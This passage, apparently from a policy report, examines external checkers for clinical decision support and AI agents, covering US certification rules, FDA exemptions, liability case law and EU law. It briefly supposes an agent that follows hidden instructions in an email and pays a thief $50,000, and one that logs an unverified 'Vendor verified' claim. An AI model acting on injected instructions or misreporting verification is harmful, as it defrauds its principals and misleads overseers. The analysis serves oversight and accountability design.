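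In August 2026 Epic announced that four health systems (Ochsner, Froedtert ThedaCare, Denver Health and Summit Health) had begun using CRD with three insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health. Sixteen more insurers were testing it. The health systems had previously kept their own lists of each insurer's requirements, which took time to maintain and caused delays when out of date.

This is the clearest case so far of competing companies using CDS Hooks because a deadline was coming. All three insurers went live more than five months early, so they may have wanted the connection anyway, perhaps to save on phone calls. The announcement comes from a vendor and has no figures on accuracy or time saved. It also does not show that the industry is ready for January, because the rule covers far more than nineteen insurers and a test in August is not the same as a working service.

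Better evidence will take a while. Under HTI-4, a vendor that certified before 31 August 2026 has to test its product in real use during 2027 and submit the results in March 2028, more than a year after the insurers' deadline.

### What a faster answer does not fix

One objection is that the insurer's answer may be wrong. Suppose a hospital orders 1,000 scans a month, and its staff spend ten minutes checking whether each one needs approval. Automating this would save about 167 hours, worth $6,700 at $40 an hour. If the insurer wrongly answered "no approval needed" for six of those scans and then refused to pay $1,200 for each, the hospital would lose $7,200, more than it had saved.

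These numbers are invented. The hospital's own lists also contain mistakes, so it matters which source is wrong more often. The insurer should know its own rules best, but its customer service staff, CRD service and claims department may use different databases, none of which the hospital can inspect. The identifier in the reply at least lets the hospital prove what the insurer told it.

The more serious objection is that knowing a scan needs approval doesn't get it approved. Somebody still has to review the request, and the review can be slow or mistaken. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI vendors to help review requests in six states. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises records from the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They show that in the first three months, Medicare sent compliance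 demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, bringing the total to 84%. Most patients whose requests went to human review therefore had to wait for an approval they were entitled to. The pilot may be meant to work this way, with software clearing the easy cases and people handling the rest, but the vendors earn part of their income from the savings on denials.

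Making approval requests cheaper and easier could even increase their number. An insurer that requires approval for a treatment pays for the reviews and annoys its doctors, which gives it some reason to limit how many treatments need approval. If reviews become cheaper and less annoying, it may require approval for more treatments. A company that makes it very easy to send agents' actions for human approval could likewise end up requiring approval for more actions.

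### Disclosure about predictive tools

Certification can also require vendors to explain their checkers. ONC tried this in its HTI-1 rule, which applied the requirement to what it calls predictive decision support. These tools learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The category includes a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, but not the warfarin service in the earlier examples, because that service applies a rule that a person wrote.

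From January 2025, a certified EHR that came with such a tool had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. These included who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the facts and the risk practices up to date. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

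The label covered tools that the EHR's own developer supplied. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that it did not cover another company's tool, even if the tool's output reached clinicians through the certified EHR. A hospital that plugged in an outside sepsis model through CDS Hooks therefore had to get the facts from the model's maker. The rule was strictest about EHR developers' own checkers, which makes some sense because they were the hardest to replace, but it did little to help hospitals compare independent ones.

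ONC's final HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removes the label. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December and a few provisions start on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In December 2025, ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed tamper-resistant audit records, safety-focused design and quality management among the planned removals. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule keeps the basic privacy, security, usability and quality management requirements.

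| Requirement | Under the final HTI-5 rule |
|---|---|
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Removed |
| Risk management for predictive tools | Removed |
| Periodic updates to both | Removed |
| Basic security and quality management | Kept |
| CDS Hooks and the prior authorization criteria | Absent from the list of criteria the rule deals with |
| Ban on information blocking | Unchanged |

ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital committees that decide which tools to buy and keep.

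The commenters have the better argument. A committee choosing between two sepsis models could use the 31 facts about each model, and could later compare the promised accuracy with the actual results, even though nobody should have expected a clinician to read them while placing an order. ONC's point about cost is harder to dismiss, because writing and updating a label for every tool takes real work, and there is little evidence that the labels, which had existed for less than two years, made care safer.

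Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system will probably get them, but a rural hospital with no AI committee may not know what to ask for. Many decision support tools fall outside the device regulator's reviews. From the end of December, an EHR can be certified for calling an outside checker, but federal certification will not require anyone to disclose how a predictive checker was trained or how often it is wrong.

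### Which route is open to agents?

Only voluntary adoption is fully available today. It has worked better for agents than it did for CDS Hooks, in that several agent products already let customers install checkers, though in incompatible ways. Voluntary adoption can be enough when everybody benefits quickly, as with Infobutton, but it is harder to persuade companies to adopt an interface that can stop their products from acting.

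Certification would need a standard, and NIST has not written one for checking agents' actions, though it has begun work on related problems. In January 2026 it asked for information on agent security, and the following month it published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permission to act. A checker needs both identity and permissions, because it cannot apply a spending limit without knowing whose agent is asking. But neither document covers the message that carries a pending action to the checker or the verdict the checker returns.

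NIST's standards are also voluntary by themselves, but the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill described earlier, would give federal contractors a reason to follow them. Similarly, the health certification programme's software rules are optional, but customers have a reason to buy software that meets them.

Europe has come closest to a mandate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. An agent that sorts job applications would probably count as high-risk, but one that books meetings or pays suppliers usually would not. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 for most uses.

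The Act does not specify an interface, so a vendor could comply with a private approval screen that no outside checker can reach. Its one detailed rule about checking before acting covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. For other high-risk systems, European standards bodies are writing the technical details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A common format for verdicts could enter the law through such a standard, much as CDS Hooks entered US certification as part of a rule about insurance.

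Companies could also meet a requirement for human oversight by asking a person to approve every action, and most dangerous actions might still get through, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. An automated checker that escalates just the suspicious actions would satisfy Article 14 only if someone had the time and authority to respond.

Agents that work in hospitals may get their own certification route. In the final HTI-5 rule, ONC looks forward to products that combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. It also plans to focus future certification on connections that support automation and go beyond reading data. Once outside agents can write orders into a certified EHR, ONC could require the EHR to run the same checks on those orders as it runs on clinicians' orders. This would need less new work than in any other sector because the CDS Hooks criterion already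 exists.

For payments, private companies could supply the pressure to adopt outside checks. In October 2015 the main US card networks began charging counterfeit card fraud in shops to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip cards. They could similarly charge fraud losses to a host that sent an agent's payment without a signed approval from a recognised checker. Unlike the imaging mandate, this would put the cost on the party that skipped the check. It would work only where one organisation controls the money passing between the two sides, and no organisation has that role when an agent deletes a customer's files.

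## Who is responsible when a checked action causes harm?

Under US law, most of the risk falls on the clinician and the hospital, even if software contributed to the harm. Software makers can also be liable, but a patient normally has to identify what was wrong with the software, and courts have not settled which rules apply. The makers' best protection is that a professional makes the final decision, and they lose much of that protection when an agent acts without supervision.

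### One order and four possible defendants

Suppose the patient on warfarin takes the antibiotic, bleeds into his brain and is left disabled. To win a negligence claim, he must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that the defendant failed to meet the standard of care, and that this failure caused his injury. Ridgely and Greenberg, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), explain that the standard for a doctor is what a prudent doctor would have done in the same situation, not the best care possible.

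A hospital is responsible for its employees' negligence and also has duties of its own, such as keeping its equipment safe. If the patient sues over a breach of the hospital's own duties, he has to show that it knew or should have known about the flaw. He could also sue the EHR vendor or the checker's maker for negligence or under product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful.

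If the checker warned the clinician and she overrode it, she is the obvious person to sue. Suppose her written reason was that she would monitor the INR. That record helps her if she did so, but it proves that she knew about the danger if nobody ever did the test. The checker's maker has a strong defense because the checker gave the warning. The patient could argue that the maker had buried it among hundreds of useless ones, but Ridgely and Greenberg offer this only as a theory.

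If the checker had the full medication list and wrongly returned no cards, the clinician could still be liable, because a prudent doctor would know about this interaction without software. The maker's risk of liability depends on whether the patient can identify the fault. An outdated drug code, like the one that disabled the amiodarone reminder in Boston, is a specific fault that an expert can explain to a jury. But if the hospital had changed the code without telling the maker, the maker could blame the hospital.

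If the EHR never called the checker, the checker's maker bears little responsibility, unless it had promised that the check would run. The patient would ask whether the EHR vendor had told the hospital which hooks the EHR supported, and whether the hospital had ever tested the warning. A hospital that had never sent a test order would struggle to argue that it could not have known the check wasn't running.

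Finally, the clinician might follow wrong advice from the checker. Suppose she accepts its suggestion to switch to nitrofurantoin, but the patient's kidneys are too weak for it and the drug damages his nerves. Legal commentators cited by Ridgely and Greenberg expect courts to hold a doctor liable for failing to question bad advice. The checker's maker could also be liable, since the harm required both mistakes. In some states, the patient could then collect full damages from either one.

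### What courts have decided

There are few rulings to go on. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them outside medicine. None of the medical cases they describe is about an overridden warning. Ridgely and Greenberg searched a national database of jury verdicts and settlements for drug interactions and got 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims about such interactions. Many disputes also end in secret. Ross Koppel, a sociologist who studies medical software, told CAP Today in 2011 that settlements in such cases include a promise of confidentiality.

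The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's 2022 ruling in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* worries EHR vendors. In 2016 a surgeon in Virginia ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea who had just had his gall bladder removed. She entered the order at 4:34 pm, and the screen showed that as the start time. But she had chosen "once" from a menu, which moved the start to 10 am the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The real start time appeared in the list of unsigned orders, where this order was the last of 30, and the software let her sign them all without scrolling down to read it. Taylor went without continuous monitoring overnight and suffered brain damage.

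His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner, the EHR vendor, for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, partly because her experts had not ruled out other people's mistakes as the cause. The appeals court disagreed, two votes to one. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and Cerner could shift all the blame to someone else only by proving that it had not contributed "in the slightest degree". The court held that a jury could find two defects, the misleading start time and the ability to sign orders without reading them.

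Cerner's software had federal certification for its safety-enhanced design, but the certification did not end the case, because the grandmother's experts relied on separate industry standards for usability. Cerner had also received a similar complaint from another hospital in 2009 and responded by making the start time a brighter colour at that hospital.

The dissenting judge pointed out that hospital staff had missed a second order for the same monitoring and skipped a check of Taylor's vital signs. He thought such lawsuits would discourage useful technology. The staff's mistakes were serious, but only Cerner could correct the displayed time, because it had built the software so that hospitals could not alter that feature. The ruling is not binding on later cases, and it decided only that a jury should hear this one.

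The software maker fared better in the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson, 29, had a heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise's software rated his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Sampson died of a congenital heart condition less than three weeks later.

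The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The family had not alleged that the program's design was negligent, and one of their own experts blamed the clinic for using it on such a young patient. But the court allowed a fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing, which had promised to spare patients months of searching for the right diagnosis. It also revived the claims against the doctors, but on procedural grounds, so the ruling does not settle how far a doctor may trust a "normal" result. The maker of a checker may face more risk from sweeping marketing promises than from a modest description of what its software does.

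Courts also disagree about whether software is a "product". Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a law firm's review, reports that most US decisions suggested it was not, but considers the question open after the Cerner ruling. Mello and Guha find that even where product liability applies, plaintiffs have to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it did. This is especially hard with AI. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026), from the same firm as the *Horizons* review, found no clear framework yet for claims against AI developers.

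### Contracts that shift the cost to users

Makers of medical software borrow an argument from drug law called the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, a drug company can usually meet its duty to patients by warning their doctor, who then weighs the risks for each patient. The argument fits software that shows the doctor a card explaining a drug interaction, but it fits hidden errors poorly because the doctor cannot weigh a risk she has no way to notice.

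Koppel and the software designer David Kreda (2009) attacked the use of this argument in vendors' contracts. Penn Medicine's summary of their article lists software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses, and software that removed warnings about fatal allergies. Under "hold harmless" clauses, hospitals took responsibility for such errors even if their staff had followed the vendor's instructions exactly. Most contracts also stopped hospitals from disclosing the faults, even to other hospitals that used the same product.

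A hold harmless clause can determine who finally pays damages, though it does not bind the patient, who never signed it. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. In a state that divides damages by fault, the vendor owes $700,000 and the hospital $300,000. But if the hospital has agreed to cover all the vendor's losses, it ends up paying the full $1 million.

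Nobody knew how common these clauses were, because the contracts were confidential. A vendor interviewed by CAP Today defended them as normal throughout the IT industry, and The Health Care Blog argued that a vendor's first draft is only a starting point for negotiation. A 2020 federal rule has since barred developers of certified software from imposing most restrictions on discussing safety problems, but it did not ban hold harmless clauses.

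Hospitals may now have more bargaining power, because many AI developers are competing for their business. Mello and Guha recommend contracts under which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for poor installation or misuse. With a shared interface, however, one error can fall into both categories. If the EHR leaves out the medication list and the checker reports "no warning" when it should report an error, the hospital's system supplied too little data and the developer's software handled the gap wrongly. The contract should specify who is responsible for missing data.

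### Ignored warnings as evidence

An EHR usually records the warnings that clinicians dismiss, and if a patient is injured after even one dismissed warning, the patient's lawyer can use that record in court. Ridgely and Greenberg describe an unfair position for doctors, who may get more warnings than anyone could read while the software records that they ignored them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" drug interactions.

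The same records can help the defence. Pharmacists at that hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in just 3.2% of them. A dismissed warning is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the lawyer can show that the warning deserved attention.

Records can count against companies as well. In the Cerner case, the complaint from 2009 helped show that the vendor knew about the danger. Feedback sent through CDS Hooks could have the same effect. If 50 doctors override a card with the comment "wrong dose", its maker can hardly deny knowing about the problem. A maker worried about liability might prefer not to collect feedback, but it would then miss faults it could have fixed before anyone was hurt.

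Ridgely and Greenberg argue that fear of lawsuits is one reason for excessive drug interaction warnings. Vendors' lawyers advised that the companies could be liable for an interaction missing from their lists, so vendors included almost every interaction and used contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity ratings.

A made-up example shows how a vendor can save money by keeping a warning that costs more than it is worth. Suppose a warning about a rare drug interaction appears 200,000 times a year and takes five seconds to dismiss. At $150 an hour, it uses about $41,700 of clinicians' time a year. Without the warning, the interaction would injure one patient every ten years, at a cost of $2 million. If clinicians heed only one warning in ten, the warning prevents one injury a century, which is worth $20,000 a year. That is less than the cost of the clinicians' time, even before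 counting the effect of fatigue on how they respond to other warnings. But if the vendor removed the warning and had a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit over each injury, its expected cost would be $10,000 a year. The vendor doesn't pay for the clinicians' time, so it keeps the warning.

The evidence that vendors behave this way is mostly expert opinion, and Ridgely and Greenberg worked on a government-funded project to produce a shorter list of serious interactions. They also concede that too many useless warnings could count as a design defect, so it is unclear which choice is legally safer. Hospitals that use Medi-Span have switched off many of its warnings, so contracts do not prevent all changes.

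### When is decision support a medical device?

Some decision support is legally a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in guidance issued on 29 January:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or continuous measurements such as heart traces.
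- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The warfarin service could qualify for the exemption, since the guidance lists drug interaction warnings as an example of exempt software. It also lists a warning about low potassium for patients prescribed digoxin, much like the Arden rule described earlier. To meet the last condition, the maker should explain in plain language where the rules come from, what data the software used and what data was missing. The sample card shows the latest INR but no source for the interaction, so the maker would have to supply one elsewhere, such as in the product's documentation.

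Software can lose its exemption from the device rules when its advice is for urgent decisions. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the basis for the advice and is more likely to trust the computer. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that many health care settings could count as time-critical.

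A hard stop that the clinician cannot override might also fail, because it directs the clinician's decision instead of informing it. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The test depends on what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so a card with a full explanation can be exempt even if every clinician closes it within five seconds. The exemption does not protect the maker from lawsuits. Being classed as a device sometimes does, because federal law blocks certain state claims about some devices that FDA has already reviewed.

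### When no professional makes the decision

The learned intermediary doctrine, the FDA exemption and many hold harmless clauses all rely on a trained person to review the software's advice. Often no such person reviews an agent's actions. Suppose a company's agent follows hidden instructions in an email and, after the checker approves the payment, pays a thief $50,000. Nobody can sue the agent because it is not a legal person, so the possible defendants are the company, the agent's vendor and the checker's maker.

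If the agent harms an outsider, the company that used it is most likely to be liable. Almost every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault, so the law does not settle how to divide the loss.

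A vendor could argue that its customer plays the doctor's role, since the customer chose the tools and wrote the policies. That is plausible for a bank with its own security team, but not for a family that uses an agent to book holidays. The vendor would have trouble blaming an employee who clicked "approve". Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a vendor can no longer easily claim that it expected employees to catch one. It would have similar trouble blaming the thief. A stranger's crime can free a careless company from liability if nobody could have foreseen it, but prompt injection is a well-known attack.

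US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, so product liability would probably not help the company recover its $50,000. If the checker's terms limit the maker's liability to a year's fees, the company may recover only that much. Contracts therefore matter even more for payment agents than for medical software, where the typical injury is physical.

The FDA exemption covers recommendations to health professionals, so a checker that sends its verdict straight to a clinical agent's runtime would not qualify. If the checker is for diagnosis or treatment, its maker should expect device regulation. Requiring a doctor's approval would help only if the doctor had the time and information to review each decision.

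The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers software, including AI, whether the customer installs it or uses it in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it, so the maker of a checker must consider those effects too.

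The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove and the claim is likely to be true. A maker cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and its liability to that person stays the same even if someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.

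This would be a large improvement on US law for the bleeding patient. The company that lost $50,000 would gain nothing, because the directive protects only individuals and covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national laws still govern most other claims. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

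### Do signed records reduce liability?

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a specification from a banking standards body, advertises its signed records as a "Liability Shield". Before an agent acts, it must declare its intent, present a signed permission and pass a policy check. The protocol stores each step in a hash-chained ledger, where every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so the later fingerprints no longer match if somebody alters an old entry.

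This makes tampering easier to detect, but the ledger cannot reveal an action that never passed through it. A company that controls the whole ledger could also hide a change by rebuilding the ledger from the altered entry onwards, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent fingerprint.

A genuine record may still contain a false statement. In BIAN's example, an agent approves a $4,200 invoice and gives the reason "Vendor verified, within delegated limit". The ledger can prove that the agent submitted this sentence, but not that anybody verified the vendor. If the vendor turned out to be fake, the record would show that the company had paid based on an unsupported claim.

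Signed records help a party that behaved carefully and hurt one that did not, much as the override log can help or hurt a doctor, so "shield" is the wrong word for them. They can make a dispute shorter and cheaper, and in Europe they can help a company avoid the presumption that follows a failure to disclose evidence. BIAN also points to articles of the EU's AI Act on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Following those articles is sensible, but it does not decide who pays for an injury, just as federal certification did not keep Cerner from facing a trial.

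BIAN's promise that no agent, operator or platform can bypass the protocol could create liability. If a vendor repeated that promise to customers and an agent then made a payment through an unprotected shell, the customer could sue over it, as the Sampson family did over HeartWise's marketing.

An interface should record enough to distinguish a bad warning from a missed one, and a missed one from a check that never ran:

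| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The exact action the host will carry out, and what the approver's screen displayed | Did the person approve what actually happened? |
| Every call to the checker, including skipped calls and timeouts | Did the check run? |
| The data sent, and any requested data that was missing | Could the checker have known? |
| The versions of the rules, model and settings, and who last changed them | Where was the fault? |
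| The verdict, its reason, and whether anyone saw it | Was the warning adequate? |
| Who overrode or approved it, why, and with what authority | Who made the decision? |
| What the host did next, and the result | Did this action cause the harm? |

CDS Hooks provides only part of the evidence needed to assign responsibility, because its feedback does not record cards that nobody saw and HL7 does not require a signature on the order or the reply. For agents, the host should sign its request, and the checker should sign a reply that includes the request's fingerprint. Each side should keep both signed messages so that neither can later change the record on its own.

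These records have to last as long as people can sue. Under the EU directive, that is generally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Storing medical or financial details for that long creates a privacy risk. To limit it, the hospital or company can keep the full data while the checker's maker keeps only the fingerprint, which can be used later to check that the data are unchanged. But a fingerprint cannot restore lost data, so the contract should also specify who bears the loss if the original disappears.
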